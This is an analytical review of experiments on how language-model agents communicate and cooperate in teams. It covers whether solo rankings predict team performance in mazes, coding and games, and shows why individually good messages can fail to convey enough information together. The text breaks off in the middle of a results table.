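To find out what a message does, one has to change it and leave everything else alone. Lowe and colleagues propose measuring the effect as the causal influence of communication. For a single situation, it is

I = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a|m) log₂ [p(a|m) / p(a)]

Here p(m) is the probability of message m, p(a|m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after message m, and p(a) is that probability averaged over all messages. Suppose there are two equally likely messages, each requesting a different action. If the listener behaves the same way after either message, I is 0. If it always takes the requested action, I is 1 bit, and if it does so 90% of the time, I is about 0.53 bits. This quantity measures only how strongly messages affect the listener, so an experiment on CRAFT would also have to count how often the Builder makes a verified move.

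One such experiment would have Directors running on GPT-4.1-Mini and on Mistral-7B each write messages for the same saved board from the middle of a game. The same Builder would then receive each set of messages many times, with the same list of verified moves. In the actual games, the boards diverge after a few moves, so a weak team's Directors may be asking for removals because they face a worse board. Using the same board for every comparison would remove that difference.

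In a second experiment, the experimenter would edit single messages. Suppose the right move is to place a small green block on top of the left-hand stack. The experimenter would write a clear request for that move and a vague one, such as "my left side needs something green", then a clear and a vague request for a wrong move. If clarity itself is harmful, the Builder should do worse with the clear request even when the requested move is right. If the harm comes from clear requests for wrong moves, clarity should help when the move is right and hurt when it is wrong. Changing only the layer in a message would show how many failures come from Directors naming the wrong layer.

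The experimenter could also give the Builder messages from an unrelated game. If the Builder still made verified moves just as often, the original messages were contributing little. Deleting the messages is less informative than it seems. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages contained nothing useful, and they recommend training agents separately with and without communication. GPT-4o-mini would not need retraining, but a Builder that must match its moves to the Directors' wishes may only ask questions if it receives no messages. A fair test would give it new instructions for working alone.

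Each comparison should then continue for the rest of the game. A verified move improves the board now, but the software doesn't look ahead. A message that helps on one turn may still be a poor use of the 20 turns.

### Which part of the finding survives?

Some comparisons within CRAFT avoid the differences between the two groups. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, come from the same company and ran at the same temperature and token limit. Their Directors had the same personalities, targets and Builder. GPT-4.1-Mini's messages scored higher, but its teams made about half as much progress as GPT-4o's. The gap in progress is nearly four times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance, even allowing for the pair having been picked after seeing the results.

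Among the open-weight models, Qwen-32B also fell far behind Qwen-7B despite slightly better message scores. This pair is less well matched because Qwen-32B ran in a compressed form that may have weakened it. But Qwen-72B ran in the same form and made far more progress than Qwen-32B.

These comparisons are good evidence that, in this game, a model whose individual messages score well may still direct a weak team. Doubts about the graders don't undermine this much, since a less accurate grader's scores would also be an unreliable guide to which team will build well. But those doubts do make it less certain that GPT-4.1-Mini's messages were really better than GPT-4o's, and so that the ranking reversed.

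CRAFT doesn't provide enough evidence for the stronger claim that the quality of the messages caused the poor results. GPT-4.1-Mini differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides how well it writes to a Builder, including how often its teams try to remove blocks. The clearer messages may also ask for the wrong move more often, in which case those mistakes could account for all of the harm.

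## Do model rankings also change between solo and team work in other experiments?

In the maze experiments by Davidson and colleagues, nearly all of the 32 models did worse in pairs than alone. A drop like this doesn't show that a model's solo rank fails to predict its rank in teams, or that the ranks reverse.

Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 alone. If their teams score 60, 50 and 40, every team does worse than its model did alone, but the best model still makes the best team. If team scores are unrelated to solo scores, solo tests don't help in choosing a model for a team. If the teams score 40, 50 and 60, the ranking has reversed, and the best solo model makes the worst team. Rankings reversed in CRAFT and in an experiment on withheld information, where OpenAI's o3 did worse than the smaller o3-mini. Most of the other evidence supports only a weaker claim, either that models score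 lower in teams or that solo scores don't predict team scores.

### The drop in the mazes

The mazes were six cells wide and six cells high, with walls in 30% of the cells and a shortest route of about seven to nine steps. Each partner's copy hid a random half of the cells. The partners could talk in any way they liked for up to 50 turns. Their score was

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from their last valid position. Partners who stopped two steps short on an eight-step route would score (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75.

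Half of the models solved the mazes almost perfectly when they worked alone with the full map. About a third did clearly worse when, still working alone, they had to combine two half-hidden copies of the map. Performance dropped further in pairs, and Davidson and colleagues think it unlikely that the limits on turns or text length caused this.

Small misunderstandings could cause a large drop, because the partners have to agree on every step. If they get each step right 95% of the time, they will complete an eight-step route only 66% of the time.

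The comparison isn't entirely even, because a solo model could review its route before submitting it, while a pair had to commit to one move at a time. The grading software also made some scores too low. It didn't recognise the notation used in GPT-5's few failed games, and it couldn't track some pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 that split up to explore separately. These grading errors are too rare to explain a drop in nearly every model.

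The drop also isn't a fixed cost of working together. GPT-5 lost almost nothing in pairs, even on mazes of 8×8 and 10×10 cells.

### Did the order of the models change?

Larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, usually did better in pairs as well. In Davidson and colleagues' chart, which appears to list the models by their score in pairs, reasoning models take the first eight places. Among them is Grok-3-mini, a small model from xAI, which is surprisingly fourth, ahead of the larger Grok-3 in 14th place and Moonshot's very large Kimi K2 in 17th.

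In these results smaller models beat larger ones, but the smaller models weren't necessarily worse at working alone. Grok-3-mini reasons before it answers and the other two don't, so it may simply be better at mazes. Small models trained to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation, got worse in pairs by more than most models did. xAI reportedly didn't distill Grok-3-mini, which may partly explain why it did so well.

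The solo scores were also unlikely to predict how the models would rank in pairs, because half of the models scored close to the maximum. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini could both solve the mazes alone, but o3 did far better in pairs. A harder solo test might have separated them. On larger mazes, most models did much worse when they had to combine the two copies of the maze alone, but GPT-5 and o3, the top two models in pairs, continued to do well up to 12×12. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that solo skill fails to predict which models will do well in pairs, though it does provide strong evidence that pairs can do worse than solo agents.

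### Agreeing on what the words refer to

One reason for the drop is poor grounding. Grounding is the work partners in a conversation do to make sure they understand each other's words in the same way. In the mazes, they have to agree on how to name the cells, what the symbols mean and where they are.

In one game between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent named cells by row and then column, without saying so, while the second used column and then row. The mismatch wasn't apparent at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order.

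The first agent suggested moving right to (1,2), which was open. The second replied that (1,2) was a wall, because in its coordinate system those numbers meant the cell below the start. It suggested moving down instead, which led into that wall. The first agent agreed and called the downward move safe, although its own map showed an open path at (1,2).

The contradiction should have warned the agents, because both maps came from the same maze. A cell couldn't be open on one and a wall on the other unless an agent had made a mistake or the two were naming cells differently. The first agent had also wrongly listed the hidden cell below the start as open, which made the bad move look better. But the second agent's report of a wall was true, and it did harm only because its partner read the coordinates differently.

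In one example opening, o3 set out a complete coordinate system, stated where the pair was starting, asked for the missing cells and proposed a next step. GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but proposed no system for naming cells. Davidson and colleagues also had language models label a large sample of games for signs of grounding. Games with more of these signs had better final scores, even after controlling for model family and route length. This is only a correlation, and the labels may contain errors, but the researchers also ran experiments in which they changed which agent opened the conversation.

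### Who speaks first

When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. The margins of error were 0.04 and 0.06, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The models' solo scores can't explain it either, because they were the same in both cases.

Imitation seems to be part of the explanation. In one example where GPT-4.1-mini sent the first message, o3 partly copied its way of writing. Although o3 still proposed coordinates, it looked only for a good next step and no longer tried to establish the whole map. When o3 went first, GPT-4.1-mini tended to adopt its conventions.

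Davidson and colleagues used this in a method they call relay inference, in which one model replaces another mid-conversation. They let o3 and a weak model play the first two, four, six or eight turns, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weak model. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results for both GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only its own half of the maze when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have given the solution away. The message mainly gave the weak models a shared way to describe the maze.

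Relay inference was less useful in the other direction, when two weak models started and o3 later replaced one of them. The longer the weak models had talked before the switch, the more trouble o3 had recovering the game. This fits the imitation explanation, but a game that has gone badly is also harder to recover for other reasons.

Which model makes the best partner also depends on the model it is paired with. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short messages, which worked well when it was paired with a copy of itself. But when paired with Flash-Lite, it did worse than the weaker but wordier Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the same partner. This reversal applies to one partner, not to the models in general. Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of themselves than with each other.

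Pairs of o3 and a weaker model scored below pairs of two o3 models, even though o3 could veto any move. The stronger model did not fully make up for its weaker partner. Grok-3-mini was better than most at making up for a partner's weaknesses. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, and Grok-3-mini went back over what each of them could see until Gemini recognised its mistake.

### Coding agents in pairs

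*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on programming tasks, but the order of the models did not change. Its 652 tasks are drawn from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task involves adding two features to the same program, and in 77% of the tasks the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict if they are merged without coordination.

In the solo condition, one agent adds both features. In the paired condition, each agent adds one feature in its own copy of the program, and software then merges the two copies. The agents can send each other messages at any time, but neither can see the other's code. A task counts as solved if the finished program passes the tests for both features.

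| Model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved in pairs | Pairs as a share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 73% |

All five models, which date from 2025, solved fewer tasks in pairs than alone, but their ranking was the same. If solo rank were unrelated to rank in pairs, the two rankings would match exactly only 1 time in 120.

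Khatua and colleagues conclude that coding ability doesn't predict coordination ability. That is reasonable if coordination ability means the share of its solo performance that a model keeps in a pair. By that measure, MiniMax-M2 does worst and the weakest coder does best. Solo scores can still help in choosing a team, since GPT-5 does best both alone and in pairs, but they exaggerate how much models differ in pairs. Working alone, MiniMax-M2 solved 95 more tasks than Qwen3-Coder, but in pairs it solved only four more.

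Diyi Yang, the senior researcher on the project, goes further in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) and calls social intelligence, not coding skill, the key bottleneck. The version of the study that Khatua and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2026 includes a human comparison, which addresses the objection that anyone would find it harder to work in separate copies and merge the results. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while the agents solved three out of ten. On tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models still failed about half the time. Coding skill therefore can't explain the whole drop, though it still largely determines the order of the models.

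Exchanging messages didn't help the pairs solve more tasks. After an ordinary merge, GPT-5's pairs passed the tests on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. But when Khatua and colleagues used software to repair the simpler merge conflicts, the figure was 27.9% either way. The agents had mostly used their messages to avoid editing the same lines, and the software could often fix the resulting conflicts anyway.

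In one task, two agents had to add settings to the same function. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly said that one setting should be off by default, but the second later reported it as on, and neither noticed the discrepancy. The task failed, even though the details they shared about line numbers were precise and useful.

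Some agents had the right information and didn't act on it. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to cases where one agent had clearly explained what it was doing but the other worked as if it hadn't been told. They attributed another 32% to broken promises and 26% to failures to communicate. In a separate experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent came with an extra feature, as in the main experiment, part of that fall would be due to the extra work.

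### A game in which the team did better

Teams sometimes score at least as high as solo agents. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game and gave them tasks that need different skills. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. Each agent takes one action per round, and sending a chat message counts as an action.

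Teams of Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the tasks, while a single Gemini agent with all the roles and items completed 28.6%. Shu and colleagues probably tested the single agent on the 35-task subset they used for other comparisons, because 28.6% equals 10 out of 35 and is impossible with the full set of 100 tasks. The teams completed 54.3% of that subset, so their advantage doesn't depend on the choice of tasks. They may have done better because a team of ten can do much more before time runs out than a single agent with one action per round. In the mazes, by contrast, an extra agent added no capacity that the task needed.

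Communication also mattered in this game. Teams that couldn't chat completed only 22.9% of the tasks, or 17.6% when they were given a plan written by people. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents with a fixed plan got stuck when a teammate fell behind, because they couldn't find out or change the plan. When one agent could read all the messages and coordinate the others, success rose to 60.0%.

Sending more messages was a different matter.

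| Model | Tasks completed | Chat messages per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 7.5 |

GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages of the four and came third. On the tasks it failed, it spent 26% of its actions on chat, which left fewer for mining and forging. DeepSeek sent the fewest messages and came last. On average, it sent its first message in round five, while the others started in the first or second round. In provisional results, a fifth model, Gemma 4 26B, sent 47.5 messages per task, more than GPT-5 Mini, and had a success rate of 34.7%.

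With 100 tasks per model, the nine-point gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini could be due to chance, so GPT-5 Mini's third place isn't certain. A safer conclusion is that the number of messages is a poor guide to success. It is also a poor measure of the messages' quality. Shu and colleagues give a solo score only for Gemini, so their results can't show whether solo rank predicts team rank.

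### What one member adds to a team

The mazes and the coding tasks mostly compare teams of identical models. In a mixed team, the question is how much each member contributes. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, measure this by removing one model and seeing how far the team's score falls:

contribution of model i = score of the full team − score of the team without i

They call this the leave-one-out contribution. It is a simpler substitute for the Shapley value, a game theory measure that averages what a member adds across every order in which members could join the team.

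In an invented example, three models answer 100 questions. Models A and B both score well but get nearly the same questions right, while C scores lower but gets some right that A and B both miss.

| Team | Questions right |
|---|---|
| A alone | 70 |
| B alone | 68 |
| C alone | 40 |
| A and B | 72 |
| A and C | 84 |
| B and C | 83 |
| A, B and C | 85 |

The full team loses 2 points without A, 1 without B, and 13 without C. By this measure, C contributes the most, although it is the weakest model.

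By Shapley value, C ranks last instead. This value is the average of what a member adds across the six orders in which the three could join. A adds 70 in each of the two orders where it joins first, 4 when it joins B alone, 44 when it joins C alone, and 2 in each of the two orders where it joins last. Its average is 32. The same calculation gives 30.5 for B and 22.5 for C.

The two measures can disagree because a model's solo score counts toward its Shapley value but not its leave-one-out contribution. Feng and colleagues use leave-one-out because it needs only nine measurements for a pool of eight models, while the Shapley value needs one for each of 256 combinations. They report that the two measures are correlated in their data, but using leave-one-out still makes it easier to find that solo scores don't predict contributions.

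The experiments covered five pools of models, 12 sets of questions and 12 ways of combining the models. The methods fall into three families, which send each question to one model, have the models discuss it, or train the models or parts of the system to work together. In 12 of the 15 combinations of pool and family, models' solo scores had no statistically significant relationship with their contributions to the team.

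The three exceptions all came from two pools of models. One pool had four small specialists, including one for mathematics and one for coding, and the other had eight varied models from academic research. The relationship was weak even in these pools, with a correlation of at most 0.29. Among larger general-purpose models, including the proprietary ones, solo scores did not predict how well a model did in a team.

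This is the best evidence here for the claim that solo strength fails to predict a model's value in a team, but it has two weaknesses. If several models can answer the same questions, removing any one of them makes little difference, and the difference measured is largely noise. The correlations also pool results from all 12 question sets, so they partly reflect how hard each set is and don't directly show whether the better model contributes more on a given set.

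None of the 15 correlations is stronger than 0.29 in either direction, so the results don't show that the rankings reverse, which would require clearly negative correlations. The results also don't show that teams do worse than solo agents. Combining models raised scores by 11.5 points on average, though not necessarily over the team's best member.

### Rewarding the team's answer

If solo skill and usefulness to a team are different, training a model for one may not produce the other. Feng and colleagues tested this by training Qwen 3.6 27B in a team with three larger models that stayed fixed. They used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. The reward depended on the team's final answer, so the model could earn it when its own answer was wrong and miss it when its own answer was right.

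Ideally, the reward would be R − b, where R is the score of the team's answer and b is what the other models would have scored without Qwen. Measuring b would require running the team again without it. But the training method compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same question, and b is the same for all of them, so it cancels out:

(R − b) − average of (R − b) = R − average of R

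If the team gets a question right in three of four attempts, each success counts as +0.25 and the failure as −0.75, whatever b is. The method then rescales these numbers, also without using b.

Feng and colleagues used three ways of combining the models on eight kinds of task, for a total of 24 comparisons. Training for the team's answer gave the best team in 21 of them. Its average gain over the untrained model was 4.0 to 5.4 points, depending on how the models were combined, while the best alternative gained 1.6 to 2.9 points.

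Two standard methods of training for solo answers also improved the team's score in most comparisons (19 and 21 of 24). In one exception, with multilingual questions, solo training raised Qwen's own score by 6.2 points but lowered the team's by 3.6, which is close to a reversal in ranking between two versions of the same model. Training for the team's answer also raised Qwen's solo score in 21 of the 24 comparisons, by 5.3 points on average, so some of the team's gain from that training may have come from Qwen becoming better at solving problems on its own.

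Solo training hurt team performance more when Feng and colleagues tested the trained models on unfamiliar problems. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, teams with the two solo-trained versions scored 20 and 25 points below the team with the untrained model, while the team with the version trained for the team's answer scored 7.5 points above it. The set is probably small, since all the reported changes are multiples of 2.5 points, as they would be with 40 problems. If there were 40, the gain would be three more problems solved and the losses would be eight and ten fewer.

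## Why can good messages fail to add up to enough information?

Joint sufficiency is a property of a whole set of messages, so a set can lack necessary information even when each message in it is true, clear and new. The smallest example has two agents and two coins.

### Two coins

The connector problem from the first section reduces to two fair coins. Each of two agents sees one coin, and the team has to say whether the results differ. Whatever each agent sees, it can truthfully report a 50% chance that they differ, so the team learns nothing from the two reports. The team could answer correctly every time if each agent reported "heads" or "tails" instead.

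The coins show why no score for a single message can settle whether a set of messages is sufficient. Let Y be the answer, B₁ and B₂ the two coins, and I(Y; X) the amount of uncertainty about Y that learning X removes, in bits. Then

I(Y; B₁) = 0, I(Y; B₂) = 0, I(Y; B₁, B₂) = 1

Neither "my coin shows heads" nor "I think the chance is 50%" reveals anything about the answer by itself, so a grader who scored each message by how much it revealed about the answer would give both a zero. But two coin reports together are enough to solve the task, while two of these probabilities don't help.

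### What a probability leaves out

Chu and Shen measure this loss in general. They compare two ideal forecasters, one who sees every agent's exact probability and one who sees all the facts behind those probabilities. Each forecaster pays a penalty, called log loss, equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. The reporting loss is the difference between the lowest average penalties they can achieve:

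Δ = R(P) − R(U)

Here P stands for the reported probabilities and U for the underlying facts. In the coin example, a forecaster who sees only the probabilities can do no better than a 50% forecast, which has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A forecaster who sees the coins has a log loss of zero, so the reports have lost all the information the coins give about the answer. Chu and Shen can calculate these values exactly because they wrote the tasks and chose all the probabilities, so Bayes' rule gives the best possible forecast for every case.

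In other tasks, probabilities lose nothing. This happens when the agents' private facts are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. In one of the tasks, a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Three agents each read a sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three also see the result of a shared inspection. Software can combine their estimates as odds:

joint odds = (O₁ × O₂ × O₃) / O_S²

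O₁, O₂ and O₃ are the agents' odds that the machine is faulty, and O_S is the odds from the inspection alone. The division is necessary because each agent's odds already include the inspection, which should count only once.

Suppose the inspection is 75% reliable and points to a fault, so O_S is 3. One sensor also points to a fault, and the other two don't. The agents' odds are then 7, 9/7 and 9/7. Multiplying them gives about 11.6, or a 92% chance of a fault. Dividing by 9, to count the inspection only once, gives the correct odds of about 1.29, or a 56% chance. A listener who doesn't know how much the reports overlap can therefore be misled even when all three are accurate.

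With this correction, the reports of both Qwen models that Chu and Shen tested gave the right forecast for all 32 combinations of readings. The same method produced the 44 correct verdicts out of 60 on the fuller connector task, in which a product must also meet requirements for capacity and temperature. Both Qwen models and Gemma got this score. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the problem was what the agents were asked to report. For instance, when an order has the lowest requirements and a product has the highest ratings, both agents report 50% whether or not the connectors match.

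Chu and Shen also varied how much information the probabilities left out, using nine versions of another task. For the larger Qwen model, the observed penalty stayed within 0.02 of the calculated reporting loss. The difference was greater for the smaller one because it made mistakes in estimating probabilities and in reading the full facts.

### Choosing what to send

Chu and Shen call a form of message sufficient if it can preserve everything the joint decision needs. The agents must also select the relevant facts, and the recipient must use those facts correctly, a step Chu and Shen call utilisation.

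An agent has trouble choosing what to send when it doesn't know what its partner needs. In one lookup task, one agent has an error code, and the other has a manual that gives a yes-or-no answer for each code. If the manual has 64 entries and its holder doesn't know the code, it must send all 64 answers, at one bit each, to be sure of including the right one. If it hears the code first, the code takes six bits and the answer takes one.

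With messages limited to 64 tokens, both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the holder knew the code before writing. When the holder had to write without knowing it, simple software that sent as many entries as would fit led to 74 correct answers, compared with 66 and 69 when the models chose the entries themselves. Seven entries would have fitted, but the smaller model sent 2.8 on average and the larger one 4.9, partly because their instructions suggested at most five. All the entries were accurate, but the required one reached the final reader in only 10 and 19 cases, compared with 29 for the software, so the reader usually had to guess.

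A more compact encoding can also solve the problem by fitting the whole manual within the limit. With it, the larger Qwen model answered every question correctly without asking first. Asking first helps only if the question arrives. The smaller Qwen model made 18 errors in the versions where the code was supposed to come first, all after its agent had failed to send it. In 17 of those cases, the reader gave its wrong answer with complete certainty.

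The procedure can also cause omissions. The larger Qwen model gave the right verdict in 53 of 60 cases when agents took turns discussing the product's specifications, and in all 60 when each agent chose its facts independently. The first speaker had room for its three relevant facts, but its instructions suggested sending no more than two. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the 60 discussions.

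These small models did artificial tasks with rigid message formats, so the error rates may not hold in ordinary conversation. But the limits on what a probability can convey apply to any model.

### The theory behind CRAFT

Nath and colleagues offer a theory of how a group can fail to communicate even though each member communicates well. It starts with one speaker, who chooses a message by weighing what it would normally say against what a listener would understand:

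S(u | z, c) ∝ S_base(u | z, c) × L(z | u, c)

Here u is the message, z is what the speaker means and c is the context. S_base, the base speaker, gives the probability that the speaker would produce the message anyway. L, the imagined listener, gives the probability that a listener will understand what the speaker means from the message. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

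Suppose a Director wants a small green block on the left-hand stack. Its base speaker produces "we need green" 60% of the time and a full instruction 40% of the time. The imagined listener would understand the short version 30% of the time and the full one 90% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities for each message gives 0.18 and 0.36, so after rescaling them to sum to 1, the Director gives the full instruction two thirds of the time.

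With three Directors, the Builder hears three messages. Nath and colleagues therefore define a joint listener:

L_joint ∝ exp[λ₁R₁(u₁) + λ₂R₂(u₂) + λ₃R₃(u₃)]

R₁ is a reward for the progress resulting from the first Director's message, and λ₁ is the weight that message receives. The other terms are defined the same way for the other Directors. The rewards also depend on the board and the target, which I leave out of the formula because they are the same for everyone.

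Their theorem gives the best way for the three Directors to choose their messages together:

π(u₁, u₂, u₃) ∝ S₁(u₁) × S₂(u₂) × S₃(u₃) × L_joint

The Builder may not learn enough to find a correct move, however well each Director reasons and writes. Nath and colleagues conclude that good communication can't be reduced to the quality of any one Director's output.

### The missing interaction

The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the formula can be rearranged:

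π ∝ [S₁(u₁) exp(λ₁R₁(u₁))] × [S₂(u₂) exp(λ₂R₂(u₂))] × [S₃(u₃) exp(λ₃R₃(u₃))]

Nath and colleagues take this step themselves to check that the formula has the right form. But each bracket contains only one Director's message, so each Director can choose its best message without considering the others, and the three best individual messages make the best set. Under this formula, a group can fall short only if at least one of its members does.

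Suppose the Builder needs to know a block's colour and its position, and two Directors can see both. A message that gives either detail earns a reward of 1. If both Directors give the colour, the total is 2, the same as if one of them had given the position instead. But the Builder still doesn't know where to put the block.

Nath and colleagues write that a Director should add only what the others haven't already provided, but the rewards in the formula don't include this. Elsewhere, the theory includes the other Directors' messages as part of the context in which each Director speaks. But the proof then assumes that the Directors choose their messages independently, given what is public, which is false if they respond to each other within a turn. Even if they avoided repeating each other, the joint listener would still reward repetition as much as new information.

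An interaction term would fix this. For two Directors, the joint listener would become

L_joint ∝ exp[λ₁R₁(u₁) + λ₂R₂(u₂) + μR₁₂(u₁, u₂)]

where R₁₂ depends on both messages in a way that can't be split into one part for each, and μ is its weight. In the example, R₁₂ could be 1 if the messages together give both the colour and the position, and 0 otherwise. With three Directors, there could be a term for each pair and another for all three.

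A simple test shows whether such a term is necessary. Let F(a, b) be the value of receiving message a from one agent and b from the other, and let a′ and b′ be alternative messages. If the value is just the sum of separate rewards, then

F(a, b) + F(a′, b′) = F(a, b′) + F(a′, b)

In the coin example, let a and b be reports of the coins, let a′ and b′ be reports of the probability, and let F be 1 if the team can work out the answer and 0 if it can't. The left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 0, so no pair of separate rewards can describe this task.

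Messages interact when a listener compares possible meanings. Suppose the correct move could be a green or a red block, on the left or the right. "Green" leaves two possibilities, and so does "left". Hearing both leaves one, but hearing "green" twice still leaves two. The published formula doesn't compare possible meanings, because it scores messages only against the actual target.

The general claim is still correct, as the coin example shows, but it needs an assumption that the theorem leaves out. An experiment could test whether CRAFT's Builder responds to combinations of messages. It would take two messages from each of two Directors, give the Builder all four combinations many times on the same board, and check whether its rates of verified moves fit a model without an interaction. The Builder gave the three Directors roughly equal credit, but that doesn't answer the question because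 it concerns only the weights λ.

### Hidden profiles

Since the 1980s, social psychologists have studied groups whose members each hold only part of the relevant information. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups chose among candidates in a simulated political caucus. Each member read a partial description that made the best candidate look worse than the others, although the group's combined information was enough to identify that candidate as the best. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

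Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates it with three people and two candidates:

| Candidate | Good points that all three people know | Good points that only one person knows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 (a different one for each person) |
| B | 3 | none |

Each person knows two points for A and three for B, so all of them start out preferring B. Together they know four points for A and the same three for B. In the actual experiment, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time when every member had all the information. Collins notes in *Group deliberation* that they rarely did when the information was divided.

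Stasser and Titus suggest that discussion tends to be dominated by facts that everyone already knows, and by facts that support what people already prefer. The first effect follows from simple arithmetic. If each person independently has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 40% chance. On average, the discussion then includes about 2.4 points for B and 2.0 for A, so it can favour the wrong candidate even if nobody is biased or says anything false. The chance that all three private points for A come up is only 6%.

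Later research supports this account. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups discussed much more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had, and were less likely to find the right answer when information was divided among members. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected how good their decisions were.

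### Hidden profiles for language models

One of the 65 tasks that Li and colleagues gave to language models concerns a village that has to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four agents know that the two towns can take people in and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge to West City.
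- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by car. As with the coins, the facts matter mainly in combination. An agent that knows only that the river is below the bridge has little reason to think this decisive, and might even find it reassuring. The agents also don't know that they have different information.

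On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly less than 1% of the time before discussion and 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds. When they had all the facts from the start, they were right 73.3% of the time. Li and colleagues gave the same tasks to groups of four people, who were right 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it, and 60.4% with all the facts. GPT-4.1 therefore did better than people when both had all the facts, but worse when both had to pool them. Three tasks and 24 human groups are too few to establish that the ranking reverses.

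Neither longer discussions nor different instructions closed the gap:

| GPT-4.1 on the three tasks | Correct |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds of discussion | 10.8% |
| 10 rounds | 20.0% |
| 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Told to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Told that agents have different information | 36.7% |
| Told to share all their information | 46.7% |
| All the facts from the start, no discussion | 73.3% |

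Li and colleagues suggest that very long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. The drop between 15 and 20 rounds is small enough to be chance, but the results do show that these teams didn't need more rounds. Asking the agents to be cooperative made little difference, and asking them to be confrontational left groups without a majority for the right answer. Even the instruction to share everything closed only about half the gap. One reason may be that the standard prompt also told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences.

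Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four, 6 in groups of five, 20 in groups of six and less than 1 in groups of seven. The pattern is probably uneven because each of the larger sizes had only five tasks. The tasks also get harder as groups grow, because every member has a private fact that the group needs. If each fact had a 70% chance of coming up, all of them would come up 34% of the time in a group of three and 8% of the time in a group of seven. Larger groups could therefore fail more often even if their members communicated just as well.

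Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round, to test whether the agents had failed to share facts or failed to use them. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. The size of these gains is doubtful because the starting accuracies are oddly low. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 55.0% of the time across all 65 tasks, and had scored 88.9% on three of the 18. But 98.2% is still far above 55.0%, so disclosure clearly helped.

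Li and colleagues conclude that the agents can combine facts but fail to bring them out, though another of their results complicates this. When an extra agent summarised what the others had already disclosed, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose only to 24.1%, but Gemini's rose to 71.3%. A summary can't contain facts that nobody has mentioned, so either Gemini's agents had often shared enough and then failed to use it, or the summaries prompted them to share more.

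Agents don't always need to share everything they know. In another version, the agents spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts each and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. They then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 got 80.0% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7%, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed.

Results varied widely across the 15 models in the main comparison, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5-nano gained nothing from discussion. Li and colleagues found that accuracy with full information didn't reliably predict accuracy after discussion, although Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on both, with 98.1% when it had all the facts and 67.1% after discussion.

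### Finding the step that fails

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of divided information from the effect of discussion. Its 180 tasks involve planning menus or assigning jobs to agents with limited time and resources. In the job tasks, each of three agents knows its own resources and part of a shared budget, and one of them makes the final decision. The best possible plan scores 100, and a plan that breaks a limit scores 0. The models ran without their built-in extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

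For four models, the researchers compared three conditions on the job tasks:

| Model | Divided information, discussion | Full information, no discussion | Full information, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
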